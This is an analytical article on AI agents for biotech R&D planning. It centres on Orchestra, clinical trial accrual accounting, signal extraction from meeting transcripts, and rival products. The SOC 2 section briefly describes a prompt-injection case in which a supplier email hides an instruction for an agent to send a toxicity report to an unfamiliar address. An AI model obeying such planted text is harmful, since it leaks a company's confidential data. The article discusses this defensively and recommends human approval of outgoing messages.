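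In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run and then look for patients in existing records who would have qualified. They group these patients by the treatment their doctors chose, follow each from the same starting point and compare the outcomes. No one assigned the treatments at random, so the groups may differ from the outset. For example, doctors may have given a drug mainly to the sickest patients, which would make it look worse than it is. Statisticians can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

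The team tested EmulatRx on anonymized hospital records covering heart failure, septic shock, kidney injury, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. It reproduced many of the treatment effects reported in past trials, and flagged cases where a treatment helped one group of patients but put another at risk. Weill Cornell Medicine does not say how many effects it reproduced, so its success is hard to judge. The language models may also have encountered the published results in training, which could have influenced their choices about the analysis, even though the estimates themselves came from patient records. A prediction made before a trial's results were published would be a stronger test.

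An expert can pause EmulatRx, correct a decision and have the agents reconsider. The team says the system needs validation in other health systems and on other types of data before commercial use. EmulatRx's results concern who should take part in a trial and what to measure, so they offer little guidance on whether an agent like Orchestra's could keep the trial on time.

### Who answers for a mistake

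The main international standard for conducting trials is E6, the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. The ICH adopted the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025, and the FDA published it as its own guidance that September. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Drug Development Lifecycle* points out that the revision explicitly encourages new trial designs and digital technology. But the revision leaves the sponsor responsible for what the technology does.

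Under E6(R3), a sponsor can transfer trial activities to a service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. It must oversee the important ones, including any that the provider subcontracts. The sponsor must also get the drug to trial sites in time to avoid interrupting treatment. So if an agent misreads a delivery date and a hospital runs out of tablets, our fifteen-person biotech is still responsible. US rules make a CRO accountable to the FDA for obligations it takes over in writing, but a company that only supplies planning software would not ordinarily take over any. The biotech's claim against that company would depend on their contract.

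Under the guideline, sponsors should also validate the computer systems used in a trial, and do so more thoroughly where an error could harm participants or make the results unreliable. An agent that decides which hospital gets the last forty bottles therefore needs much more testing than one that updates the date of a board meeting.

The FDA makes a similar distinction in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. For these uses, the FDA asks companies to define exactly what they use the model for, assess the risk of a wrong answer and gather evidence that the model is reliable enough for that use. The draft does not cover AI used for operational efficiency,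 such as managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a final version may word the exclusion differently.

Most of what Orchestra is known to have offered is operational. For example, recalculating when the IND will be ready doesn't change what is in it. But the same agent, with no change to its software, could go beyond operational work if the sponsor relied on it to schedule the blood tests that show whether a dose is safe.

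## Tracking what a program costs

The public evidence that Orchestra's software tracked spending consists of a few phrases. In its October 2025 conference profile on b2match, the company said its platform connected to accounting systems and generated variance analysis, a comparison of planned and actual spending. It also promised a knowledge base for answering strategic questions, which might include whether a company can afford a second trial before raising more money.

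Orchestra wrote in an advertisement for a platform engineer that its mission was to make every R&D dollar count, and that the engineer's systems would have to handle "complex financial modeling". No public demonstration or customer's account of these functions seems to exist. The company did not name the accounting systems or explain how it calculated a variance. Cost tracking is also missing from the tasks Mills listed when OpenAI bought the company, so it may have been an ordinary software report rather than a job for an agent.

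### Why invoices are a poor guide

A budget is a plan for spending, usually divided by month and type of work. The actual cost is the cost of the work done so far, whether or not the company has paid for it. In a clinical trial, the two are hard to compare because the bills arrive late. A hospital might see a patient in April and enter the visit in the trial's database in May. The CRO checks the entry in June and bills the sponsor in July. At the end of April, the sponsor owes money for that visit but has no invoice.

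Accountants fill the gap with an accrual, their estimate of the cost of this unbilled work. They add it to the invoices for completed work to get the actual cost. A variance is the difference between the budget and the actual cost. A forecast is an estimate of what the whole trial will cost, given what has happened so far.

Prices can also change during the trial. If the sponsor adds a blood test to every visit, the CRO sends a change order, a request for payment for work outside the original contract. Vague contracts lead to arguments about what counts as extra. In *CROs In Early Drug Discovery, Part 3*, Cocklin (2025), who runs drug discovery at a research institute, advises sponsors to agree in advance when a CRO must repeat a failed experiment, so that it can't present the repeat as a change of scope. He also looks for items missing from a CRO's quote. If the quote doesn't include developing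 the laboratory test, he assumes the CRO probably won't do that work. He warns that a problem costing $2,000 to fix early can cost $20,000 later. Software that compares spending with the budget won't catch items missing from the budget.

Spending also depends on how many patients enroll. If few do, the hospitals do less work and the trial costs less than planned, so a trial in trouble can look like it is saving money.

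Clinical staff know how many patient visits took place, but they usually don't keep the accounts. In a column for the trade site MassDevice, Boutwell suggests that clinical staff track the budget and actual costs while finance manages the accruals. She warns that keeping several trackers of the same information eventually leads to reporting errors. Even with this division, finance needs the clinical team's count of visits to estimate the accruals.

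Many companies make the estimate in a spreadsheet. More than 70% of clinical-stage companies calculate accruals outside their main accounting system, according to a figure cited in *AI in Biotech Finance*, a guide from the vendor IntuitionLabs. BDO's *Automating and Simplifying Accrual Management for Clinical Stage Biotech Companies* describes this approach as slow and error-prone, and says it often takes up the time of manager-level accountants. PwC's *The evolving role of finance in pharma R&D* says that finalizing a month's accounts often takes more than 10 days. BDO and PwC both sell help with the problem. If they are right about the delay, a program manager may not see June's costs until the middle of July.

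### A trial at mid-year

Suppose our biotech budgets $1.2 million this year for 1,200 patient visits at $1,000 each. These figures, like the others for the tablet, are invented. By the end of June, 600 visits were due, but the hospitals have completed only 450, and an added blood test has raised the cost of each to $1,100. The CRO has invoiced $300,000 for this work.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
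| Budget to the end of June | 600 × $1,000 | $600,000 |
| Actual cost | 450 × $1,100 | $495,000 |
| Accrual | $495,000 − $300,000 | $195,000 |
| Variance | $600,000 − $495,000 | $105,000 under budget |
| Effect of the missing visits | 150 × $1,000 | $150,000 less |
| Effect of the higher price | 450 × $100 | $45,000 more |
| Forecast for all visits | 1,200 × $1,100 | $1,320,000 |
| Forecast compared with the full budget | $1,320,000 − $1,200,000 | $120,000 over budget |

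A manager who compared only the invoices with the budget would think the trial was $300,000 under budget. Including the accrual reduces that to $105,000, which is the net of two variances. The trial is $150,000 under budget because some planned visits haven't taken place, and the company will have to spend that money if they do. It is $45,000 over budget because each visit costs more than planned, and this overrun grows with every visit. If all 1,200 visits take place at the new price, the trial will end $120,000 over budget.

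The forecast depends on why the visits are missing. If those 150 visits never take place because patients have dropped out, the trial will cost $1,155,000, which is $45,000 under budget, but it may not produce enough data to show whether the tablet works. If the patients are only late and the hospitals continue at 75 visits a month, the remaining 750 visits will take ten months instead of six. A CRO that charges $30,000 a month to manage the trial would then add $120,000 on a different line of the budget. The variance is the same $105,000 in every case, so the agent also needs to know how many patients have withdrawn and how many are still waiting to enroll.

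### The records behind the numbers

To produce the table, an agent has to combine records that different people keep in different places.

| Record | Where it usually is | What the agent gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Finance team's spreadsheet | 600 visits by June at $1,000 each |
| Patient visits | Trial database, where hospitals enter their data | 450 completed visits |
| Contract and amendments | Shared folder | The $1,100 price and the date it took effect |
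| Invoices | Accounting system | $300,000 billed so far |
| Enrollment and withdrawals | CRO's trial management system | Whether the missing visits are late or lost |

These records rarely share labels. The trial database may list a visit as patient 014, week 8, hospital 7. The CRO's invoice has one line for June hospital fees in Poland, and the accounting system files that invoice under the CRO's name and a general code for clinical costs. The agent has to work out which visits the line covers. A language model is useful for this because suppliers word their invoices and amendments differently, and fixed rules can't handle every wording.

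Connecting to the accounting system would have given Orchestra's software the invoices and any accruals that the finance team had already entered, but not everything it needed. If finance had not yet entered June's accrual, a variance report based on that system would have been wrong by $195,000. Orchestra's platform also read study reports and tracked progress, so it may have been able to estimate the missing cost, but the company did not claim that the platform calculated accruals.

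Several kinds of wrong match could affect the result. For example, if the agent missed the contract amendment and used the old price of $1,000, it would put the actual cost at $450,000 and the accrual at $150,000, both $45,000 too low. It would also forecast a total of exactly $1.2 million, so the company would have no warning of the overrun.

A misfiled invoice is harder to notice. Suppose the agent assigns $110,000 of the CRO's Phase 2 invoices to the company's Phase 1 trial, which the same CRO ran. It then finds only $190,000 of invoices for Phase 2 and raises the accrual to $305,000 to compensate. The Phase 2 total is still $495,000, so it looks correct. But Phase 1 now includes $110,000 of Phase 2 costs, so the company has counted that money twice.

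Deposits can cause a similar error. If $80,000 of the $300,000 were a deposit for future work, the rest would cover 200 visits, and the correct accrual for the other 250 would be $275,000. The actual cost would still be $495,000, because accountants treat a deposit as an asset until the supplier does the work. An agent that counted the deposit as a cost would get $575,000. Even with every match correct, the accrual would be $22,000 too low if the hospitals had done 20 more visits but not yet entered them.

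The company's accounts would then be wrong. A private biotech might overstate to its investors how long its cash will last. A listed company might publish the wrong quarterly loss and, if the error is large enough, have to correct its published accounts.

### Condor's clinical finance agent

Condor, a San Diego company that sells finance software to drug developers, has published more about how its product handles these problems. Condor Software (2026) announced a clinical finance agent on 17 September, about a month before the Orchestra sale, and called it the world's first built for biopharma R&D. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a clinical finance agent, since Orchestra had advertised automated variance analysis for biotech companies eleven months earlier.

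According to Condor Software's *For FP&A teams* (FP&A is financial planning and analysis), a user can ask the agent why spending differs from the forecast or what it will cost to finish a trial, and get an answer in seconds rather than hours. The agent can also build a financial model of a change in the hospitals used or the timing of enrollment. It works on a platform that matches trial activity to financial accounts, tracks contract and protocol changes still in progress, and includes expected visits in the accruals when hospitals are slow to report.

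Condor describes the agent as AI reasoning on top of a "deterministic math layer". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. In our example, ordinary code would multiply 450 by $1,100, while the language model would decide which figures to look up and explain the result. This division is sensible because language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes and can answer the same question differently on different days. It doesn't prevent errors from a wrong match, since the code would still multiply 450 by the old price and produce the wrong total.

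The platform also lets users model an enrollment delay without changing the record of actual costs, according to Condor Software's *Data and Analytics*. In a shared spreadsheet, someone who tests a delay may forget to undo it, and a colleague may then copy the result into a report.

Condor's performance figures are less informative. It advertises forecast accuracy of more than 90% but doesn't explain on the same page how it measures accuracy or how far ahead it forecasts. In our example, the original budget of $1.2 million is 91% of the final cost of $1.32 million. A finance team that never updated its forecast could claim more than 90% accuracy while missing the whole $120,000 overrun.

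Condor Software's *The AI platform for biopharma R&D finance and clinical operations* also mentions growth from 4 to 15 trials with one additional employee, and $21 million in change orders that a customer challenged and rejected. The customer was a listed drug company, according to Condor Software's *Clinical Finance Agent*. It isn't clear how much of the $21 million the company would have rejected without the software, or whether the suppliers later got some of the money through a revised request.

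Vince Barella, who directs R&D accounting at Alumis, a biotech company and Condor customer, said that his team worked with "gigantic files" containing dozens of tabs and thousands of rows. Insight Partners' announcement *Condor Software Raises $24 Million Series A Funding* reported that he expected Condor to make the team 30% to 40% more efficient. His account is good evidence that the problem exists, but the percentage was a prediction, and Insight backed both Condor and Orchestra.

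CFOtech US reports that Condor claims to manage more than $19 billion in R&D spending, and names BridgeBio Pharma and Madrigal Pharmaceuticals among its customers. These customers were using the wider platform, so their business isn't evidence that the new agent works. CFOtech US also observes that suppliers in this market use AI terms to describe products that combine data integration, analytics and workflow tools. Condor describes its automated accruals as "rules-driven", which suggests that much of the calculation doesn't need a language model.

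Condor's agent looks like a closer fit than anything Orchestra described for a company with several trials under way. Our biotech would get less from it before Phase 1, when it has no patient visits to count and its money goes to the CDMO and animal studies. Orchestra wanted to cover the whole program, including this early spending.

### Why finance still has to approve

Condor advertises "fully automated" accruals and approvals. This may mean only that the software sends each entry to the right person to sign. If it means that nobody reviews the entries, a company would be unwise to use the feature for large sums.

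Part of the reason is legal. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US must personally certify its quarterly accounts, and they can't pass that duty to a software supplier. Auditors will also want evidence for a large estimate. BDO's *5 Reasons Clinical-Stage Biotechs Need Simplified Accrual Management* points out that a sponsor needs an independent understanding of what its CRO has spent, even if it trusts the CRO. An agent that took both the visit count and the price from the CRO's monthly statement would produce an accrual but no independent check on the CRO's figures. The finance team should know where each number came from and compare the visit count with the hospitals' own entries.

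Some of the decisions also require judgment. If the CRO bills $15,000 for repeating 30 blood tests that its own laboratory spoiled, an agent can find the invoice and the contract clause, but someone has to decide whether the company will dispute the charge and how likely it is to win, which affects the accrual. The accrual also depends on whether the clinical team thinks the 150 missing visits are late or lost. That opinion may depend on an unrecorded phone call with two hospitals.

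Companies normally have one person prepare an accounting entry and another approve it, so that a mistake or a fraud has to get past two people. If an agent both prepares and posts the entry, that protection disappears. The drugmaker Biogen requires people to review all information that AI generates, according to a source that IntuitionLabs cites. A two-person accounting team can't check every visit behind a $195,000 accrual, but it can check the price against the signed amendment, look at the largest invoices and ask about any hospital whose costs have jumped since May.

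They can also check later how accurate the estimate was. Comparing accruals with the real costs is a standard part of trial accounting, and Neal and Kyle (2024) set out to teach it, among other topics, in *Mastering Clinical Trial Accounting & Forecasting*. Suppose the last invoices for the visits up to June arrive in September and come to $207,000. The June accrual was then $12,000 too low, and the accountants can trace the difference to, say, a hospital that entered its visits late. After six months of these comparisons, they would know how far the agent's estimates usually miss and which suppliers cause the errors.

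## Coordinating people, documents and outside firms

News about a drug program often comes up first in a phone call or deep inside a report, and may take days to reach the schedule or the accounts. Orchestra wanted its software to find such news sooner. Its advertisement for a platform engineer described "AI driven signals extraction" from meeting transcripts, documents and operational data. Its b2match profile also listed reading scientific reports to assess progress toward milestones and building a knowledge base to answer strategic questions as functions.

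The company did not explain in either place what counted as a signal, which language model it used or how often the software was right. It wanted the new engineer to keep the system fast and affordable as it gained customers. Suppliers of language models usually charge by the amount of text. A 45-minute call produces about 7,000 words, and a toxicity report can run to several hundred pages. A common way to save money is to have a cheap model discard irrelevant passages and a stronger one examine the rest, but this misses any relevant passage that the cheap model discards by mistake.

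### One sentence from the CDMO

Suppose our biotech has a weekly call with its CDMO. In week 26 of the plan, when the drug batch is due, the CDMO's project manager says, "The batch failed its release test, and we'll retest it in two weeks." A release test checks whether a finished batch meets its specification, for instance whether each tablet contains the right amount of the drug and dissolves fast enough. The CDMO can't ship the batch until it passes.

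To use that sentence, a system first has to transcribe the call and note the date and the speakers. It uses the date to work out when "in two weeks" is. The speaker matters because a statement about the batch is more reliable from the CDMO's project manager than from a biotech employee passing on what he heard. Transcription software tends to get names and numbers wrong, so "lot 15" may become "lot 50".

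Next, a language model has to pick out the sentence from a conversation that also covers an unpaid invoice, somebody's vacation and the agenda for a site visit. It also has to interpret the sentence in context, because the failure may mean much less if an engineer adds ten minutes later that the testing instrument was faulty.

The system then matches the statement to a task. The plan lists the task as "Drug batch", while the CDMO uses a lot number or says "the batch". Earlier emails may connect the two names, and the due date can also help identify the task.

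The fourth step is to propose a change. Adding two weeks to the batch's delivery date would be wrong, because the CDMO has promised another test, not a usable batch. Under good manufacturing practice, the CDMO must investigate why the first test failed and can't simply repeat it until the batch passes. If the batch passes in week 28, the first dose moves from week 34 to week 36. If it fails again, and the company only then orders a replacement that takes 16 weeks, the first dose moves to week 52. Ordering the replacement immediately would save two weeks if the batch fails again but waste money if it passes. A good agent would therefore show both outcomes and draft a question to the CDMO about the cause of the failure.

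Finally, the system sends the proposal to a person. The program manager can correct the date, but the decision about a replacement is probably up to the head of manufacturing and whoever controls the budget.

The public evidence covers some of these steps better than others.

| Step | What happens to the sentence | Evidence that Orchestra's software did this |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the text | Software transcribes the call | Orchestra named meeting transcripts as a source |
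| Pick out the statement | A model flags the failed test | Orchestra mentioned extracting signals but did not define them |
| Match it to a task | The system links it to the drug batch | Inferred from the promise on b2match to track progress against a plan |
| Propose a change | An agent sets out two possible dates and a question | EconoTimes reports that agents assembled possible responses; that these included new dates is inferred |
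| Send it to a person | The program manager and head of manufacturing receive it | EconoTimes reports that scientists and program leaders received the responses; how they approved or rejected them is unknown |

The matching step is the least certain, but Orchestra's software must have had a list of tasks to match statements to. The job directory hotfix.jobs describes a platform that connected scientific workflows, finances and dependencies, and software can't show how tasks depend on each other without such a list.

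Taking the news from a call also avoids a problem with Orchestra's early collaboration product, which depended on the CDMO using the software too. With a call, the CDMO only has to attend the meeting. But someone then has to interpret a spoken remark, whereas a production schedule shared by the CDMO would have given the biotech a lot number and a date.

Other companies have built similar systems. Formation Bio's *A platform engineered for AI-Native Pharma* describes software that detects signals such as slow enrollment, problems following the protocol and high-risk timelines, then prepares the follow-up work for the clinical team. It collects a trial's data in one record that the agents use. Formation Bio develops drugs itself, so it can change its own staff's habits to suit the software, whereas Orchestra had to work with each customer's existing files and habits.

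### Judging a milestone from a report

Some milestones in a drug program depend only on an event, such as a contract research organization (CRO) signing the final report on a rat study. Software can check that from the signature page. Other milestones depend on what the study found, which is harder for software to check.

Suppose our biotech will go ahead with its planned doses if rats tolerate a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The report's summary describes that dose as well tolerated, but a table 140 pages later lists enlarged liver cells in three of the 20 rats that received it. The pathologist considers this a harmless adaptation to the drug.

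A system that relied on the summary would mark the milestone as met. A more thorough one would also find the table, but would still have to predict whether the FDA would agree with the pathologist. It would be safer for the software to list the dose, the number of affected animals and the page number, and let the toxicologist decide whether the company has reached the milestone.

A toxicologist can read one report in a day or two, so to save the weeks of work Orchestra promised, its agents would have to combine many documents or work out what a result means for other teams. Mills reported that Orchestra and OpenAI both wanted agents to connect scientific findings to the decisions and next steps that follow. If the toxicologist decides that the liver finding matters, for example, the first volunteers may have to start on a lower dose. The CDMO would then need to make a weaker tablet, and the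 clinic might need beds for an extra group of volunteers. The toxicologist may not know that the CDMO has already begun making the stronger tablets, but an agent with access to the whole plan could warn her the same day.

### The knowledge store

A company with fifteen employees can lose much of what it knows when one of them leaves. A new head of manufacturing might want to know why the company chose a tablet over a capsule 18 months ago. Her predecessor has gone, and the reasons are split between a slide about moisture, an email about prices and the minutes of a meeting. Orchestra intended its knowledge base for questions like this, and also for larger ones about strategy, which Orchestra promised it would answer instantly.

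Orchestra probably built its store with some version of retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method. Software cuts the company's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, ideally with links to them.

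This method finds text that resembles the question, but that text may be out of date. For example, an early document gives the tablets a shelf life of 24 months, and a later one cuts it to 12 because stored samples began to break down. Both match the question "How long can we keep the tablets?" equally well. If the model uses the early document, the company may order an extra year's supply and have tablets expire at the clinic.

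Good systems reduce this risk by recording each document's date and status and preferring the latest approved version. This works only if people mark old versions as replaced, which they often forget to do when busy. Minutes can also mislead because they often record options the team discussed and then rejected.

The store also can't contain a reason that nobody wrote down. If the former head of manufacturing chose the tablet after a conversation with an old colleague, the best answer is that the reason isn't in the files. A language model may instead give a plausible general reason, for instance that tablets usually cost less to make. The new head of manufacturing could easily mistake that for the company's actual reason and might reverse the decision when prices change.

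### How a remark becomes a wrong date

If the agent matches a statement to the wrong task, it can hide a real delay or report a false one. Suppose the CDMO is making 5-milligram and 20-milligram tablets. The first volunteers need the 5-milligram tablets, but nobody needs the 20-milligram tablets until two months later. If the 5-milligram batch fails and the agent assigns the failure to the 20-milligram batch, the plan will show plenty of time to spare and the program manager will have no reason to look further.

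An agent can also treat speculation as fact. During the call, a chemist might say that if a replacement part for the testing instrument doesn't arrive, "we could be looking at September". An agent that overlooks the "if" would put September in the plan. People also exaggerate in meetings. A CDMO that wants the client to pay for faster service may make the slow option sound worse than it is.

Old documents also cause errors in the schedule. Two days after the call, the CDMO emails that the instrument was faulty and the batch has now passed. If the system imports emails immediately but transcripts only on Fridays, it processes the email before the call transcript. An agent that relies on the latest import would then change the batch back to failed. The system needs to order statements by when people made them, including messages inside forwarded emails, which may be weeks old.

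Showing the exact words, the speaker and the date beside each proposed change would help a manager catch all of these errors. She can spot an overlooked "if" in a few seconds, but a wrong match takes longer because the sentence may look right and she would have to open older emails to find out which lot the CDMO meant.

### False alarms and the reviewer

Even an accurate system can produce many false alarms, because most of what people say and write doesn't change the schedule. In a hypothetical month, an agent examines 200 statements from calls and documents, 10 of which change the schedule. The agent catches 90% of those, or nine, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190, producing nine or ten false alarms. The program manager gets about 18 alerts, about half of them false.

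The agent's developers could make it stricter, so the table compares it with a hypothetical version that flags only 1% of the irrelevant statements but catches only 70% of the real changes. The fractions are averages over many such months.

| | Original agent | Stricter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real changes caught | 9 | 7 |
| Real changes missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Total alerts | 18.5 | 8.9 |
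| Share of alerts that are false | 51% | 21% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 93 minutes | 45 minutes |

The stricter agent saves the person who reads the alerts only about 48 minutes a month, and it misses two more real changes than the original. If either change is on the critical path, the company may lose weeks. The original agent is probably the better choice for a biotech with one drug. A manager with ten programs would spend more than 15 hours a month on the original agent's alerts, so she might prefer the stricter version or share the work with colleagues.

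The larger risk is that she stops taking the alerts seriously. In a quiet month with only two real changes among the 200 statements, the original agent would raise about 12 alerts, 10 of them false. After a few such months she may start dismissing alerts without opening the source, and could then miss a real change, such as the CDMO reporting a failed batch. A very accurate agent creates the opposite problem, since a manager who has approved 50 correct changes in a row may not read the next one.

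She also can't learn from the alerts what the agent has missed. To find that out, somebody has to read a few transcripts in full and compare them with what the agent flagged. Checking one call a month might reveal, for instance, that the agent regularly overlooks delays when people describe them politely, though it would not give a precise error rate.

She also can't judge every alert herself. She can confirm that a report is late, but she needs the toxicologist to assess the liver finding. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* argues that companies should build human review into the workflow by defining decision rights, rather than relying on a single "checker". The consultancy recommends settling who recommends, agrees, gives input, decides and carries out the work, and writing down when to escalate a problem and what quality standard the AI's output must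 meet.

For the failed batch, the agent might recommend ordering a replacement, finance would give input on the cost, and the head of manufacturing would decide. The program manager would then update the plan. The company could also agree to adjust the agent if more than half its alerts are false for three months in a row. Bain sells this kind of advice, mostly to much larger companies. In a company of fifteen, one person may hold several of these roles, but it still helps to know who can commit the company to paying for a second batch.

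### Confidential data and SOC 2

To use the software this way, a biotech has to give it some of the company's most sensitive information, which could include a chemical structure not yet patented, the results of a safety study or a discussion of how many months of cash remain. If the company is listed, an unpublished trial result could also move its share price. The law may restrict recording calls. In California, for example, everyone on a confidential call has to consent to the recording. The contract with the CDMO may also forbid the biotech from sharing details of the manufacturing process with another supplier.

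Orchestra acknowledged that its systems handled sensitive scientific data. The company was building toward SOC 2, a standard set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a SOC 2 audit, auditors examine a supplier's rules and technical measures for protecting data. Every audit covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately).

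In a Type 1 report, the auditors assess whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A careful customer would ask for a Type 2 report, in which the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a supplier has a rule that employees lose access to customer data on the day they leave. For Type 1, the auditors would check that the rule exists and that there is a way to carry it out. For Type 2, they would also pick several people who left during the period and check when each one lost access.

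Orchestra preferred that the engineer have SOC 2 experience but did not require it. That is common for a startup of its size. "Building toward" compliance could describe anything from a first list of controls to the last weeks before an audit. No public documentation shows whether Orchestra had a SOC 2 report by the time OpenAI bought it.

A clean SOC 2 report on security wouldn't show a customer how often the agents misread a transcript. It also might not cover prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document for a language model to follow. An agent that reads suppliers' emails could receive one with a hidden instruction to send the latest toxicity report to an unfamiliar address. Requiring a person to approve every message that leaves the company would limit the damage.

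There is little outside evidence about Orchestra's security. In a profile scored on 8 September 2026, API Evangelist still found no public API and gave the company 0 out of 100 for agent readiness, which measures whether other companies' agents could find and use Orchestra's software without human help. A biotech that wanted its own AI assistant to look up dates in Orchestra would have had to ask the company for a private connection, if one existed.

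The lack of a public API gives attackers one less way to try to get in, and it isn't a sign of poor security. The profile's security entry covers only the website's domain. It lists TLS 1.3, which encrypts data between a user's browser and the site, and HSTS, which makes the browser use only encrypted connections. Both are good practice, but they don't protect transcripts stored on the company's servers. API Evangelist cautions that its ratings are not security assessments or audits.

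### Kaleidoscope's approach

Kaleidoscope, which sells software for organizing life-science research, starts from requests for work rather than conversations about it. The company's *Where intelligence actually pays off in biopharma* describes a customer that orders the same laboratory test from a contract research organization dozens of times a year. In most weeks, several teams each send a separate request, pay a handling fee and wait in the queue, because none of them knows what the others are ordering.

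Software with access to all the requests could combine them into one shipment. If five teams each paid a hypothetical $1,500 handling charge, pooling would cut the total from $7,500 to $1,500. Kaleidoscope also expects faster results overall. That is plausible if the CRO handles one large order more quickly than five small ones, but a team ready on Monday may still have to wait for one ready on Friday.

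The company proposes a similar approach when a CRO has too little capacity. It says many companies give the next slot to whoever asked first or complained loudest. An agent that knows which programs matter most to the executives could instead continuously assign slots to those programs, without anyone intervening.

This avoids some of the errors that come from interpreting speech. A request states the test, the compound and the date, so the agent doesn't have to guess which batch somebody meant or whether a remark was serious. But the agent depends on the executives keeping their list of priorities up to date. If they decide in a meeting to favor a different program and nobody changes the list, the agent will keep giving the slots to the old one.

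Kaleidoscope also wants much of this to happen out of sight, writing that scientists "don't have to know this is happening". That is mostly harmless when agents pool shipments, but harder to defend when they set priorities, because a scientist who doesn't know that an agent moved her compound down the queue can't explain that her samples will spoil by Thursday. Orchestra's agents, as EconoTimes described them, present possible responses to the people responsible, which takes more of their time but gives them a chance to object.

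Kaleidoscope has published a clearer principle for handling confidential data than Orchestra did. Its software keeps active work in a shared graph, a map of how projects, tasks and data connect, and applies the same permissions to agents as to people. An agent working for a junior chemist could look up her own test results but not the board's discussion of layoffs. A knowledge store needs such a limit because an employee who would never open the board's folder might still ask an innocent question whose answer is in it. Kaleidoscope argues that agents built without such a foundation work in a demonstration but break on workflows it didn't cover.

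Kaleidoscope's argument is sensible, but the company sells the foundation it recommends. Its customer example illustrates the waste, but Kaleidoscope gives no figure for what its software saved that customer or any other. Pooling and priorities would also help our biotech very little, because it has one drug and no other teams competing for the CRO's time. The biotech's most urgent news is that the CDMO's batch has failed, and software that starts from requests would not show the failure until somebody typed it in.

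## Who used Orchestra, and what evidence there is that such agents work

Orchestra had customers, but it does not seem to have named any publicly. It came closest in its advertisement for a fullstack engineer, where it said its customers were working on neurodegeneration, cancer, metabolic disease and biomanufacturing.

Biomanufacturing, the use of living cells to make products such as antibodies or enzymes, is not a disease area, so at least one customer may have been a manufacturer rather than a drug developer. Alternatively, the entry may have been left over from Orchestra's first product, which the company also offered to makers of crops and industrial goods. The number of customers can't be determined from the list, because a single company with a cancer drug and an obesity drug would account for two of the four fields.

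Simplify repeats a claim from the site VentureCapitalTracker that Orchestra had won pilots and "dozens of biotech design partners" before it released the product generally. A design partner uses an unfinished product and tells the developer what to change, often for free or at a discount. The claim, even if true, doesn't show how many of these companies went on to pay. Orchestra had about 20 employees, who could hardly have connected dozens of companies' accounting systems and document folders to its product in a short time, so some of the partnerships may have involved little more than calls.

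In her article about the sale, Mills mentions Novo Nordisk and Moderna as partners of OpenAI, but nothing in the article suggests that either company used Orchestra's software.

### The Boston event

*Agents for R&D*, Orchestra Bio's invitation to an evening of talks and demonstrations in Boston, lists Orchestra's Ashoka Rajendra on the program with Stuart Ince of Accent Therapeutics, Dan Price of Nimbus Therapeutics, Jon Lee of Pheon Therapeutics and Adam Kraut of Metaphore Bio. Orchestra doesn't call any of these four biotech companies a customer in the invitation, and neither it nor OpenAI seems to have done so elsewhere.

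The event's format gives some reason for doubt. The invitation promised that speakers would show real problems and "exactly how they built" the solutions, and the evening ended with guests learning to build agents. Price runs computational biology at Nimbus and Kraut runs research informatics at Metaphore, so both could have demonstrated software that their own teams wrote. The last speaker, Stacy Chin, co-founded Scoutgrants.ai, which, judging by its name, is another AI startup.

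Ince is the most likely of the four to have used a product like Orchestra's, because he is Accent's vice president of program leadership and operations. He could equally have been a potential buyer, or someone with an interesting problem to describe.

The event is better evidence of whom Orchestra wanted to reach. The invitation was for biotech founders, managers and operators who were curious about AI and wanted to know where to start. The event filled up and had a waiting list, which suggests interest in agents among Boston's biotech companies, although the included dinner may also have attracted people.

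### Kinds of user

The evidence is better for the jobs that Orchestra's users did than for the companies they worked for.

| User | What the product offered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Program managers | Timelines, dependencies and warnings of delays | Orchestra named them as users |
| Scientists | Screens for managing studies, and agents to monitor them | Orchestra expected daily use; Mills reports that they could delegate tasks |
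| Executives | A shared roadmap and comparisons of plans | Orchestra named them; API Evangelist mentions roadmaps for leadership |
| Finance staff | Comparisons of planned and actual spending | Inferred from the accounting functions on b2match |
| CROs and CDMOs | Projects shared with their clients | Simplify describes this for the early product; later use is unknown |

Most of these sources describe the people Orchestra designed for. They don't show how often anyone logged in.

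Simplify also lists hiring among the things the software brought together, which would make sense in a planning tool. If the first volunteer is due to take our tablet in week 34, the biotech may need to start recruiting a clinical trial manager now. A delay to the trial would let it hire later and put off paying the salary.

The product's benefits depend on who used it most. An agent that collects updates could save a program manager many hours. A scientist who reports on one study might save ten minutes a week and also have to answer the agent's questions. Executives might save no time but learn about a delay early enough to act on it.

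### No published results

No public data appear to show how many hours Orchestra's agents saved, how many delays they caught or how accurate their forecasts were. On b2match, the company promised to replace "weeks of manual effort", but it didn't say whose effort, over what period, or how long the work took with the software. OpenAI wrote that it wanted treatments to reach patients sooner, but that was a goal for the combined business, not a result.

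It would have been very hard for Orchestra to prove that its software got drugs to patients sooner, because a startup with a few dozen customers can't run a large enough study. The time companies take to prepare an IND, for example, varies a lot. If the standard deviation is six months, a study would need about 565 programs with the software and another 565 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-month saving at the usual statistical threshold.

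A before-and-after comparison would need fewer programs but could easily mislead. Companies often buy planning software after a bad delay. Their next program will probably go better whether or not the software works, because a delay that bad is unusual.

It is much easier to test whether the agent finds news sooner than the staff do. The agent could run silently for three months, recording when it would have raised each change, while the program manager worked as usual. If ten pieces of news a month affected the schedule, the company would have about 30 pairs of dates to compare, enough to tell whether the agent is typically a day ahead or a week ahead. The company should also count false alarms and changes the agent missed.

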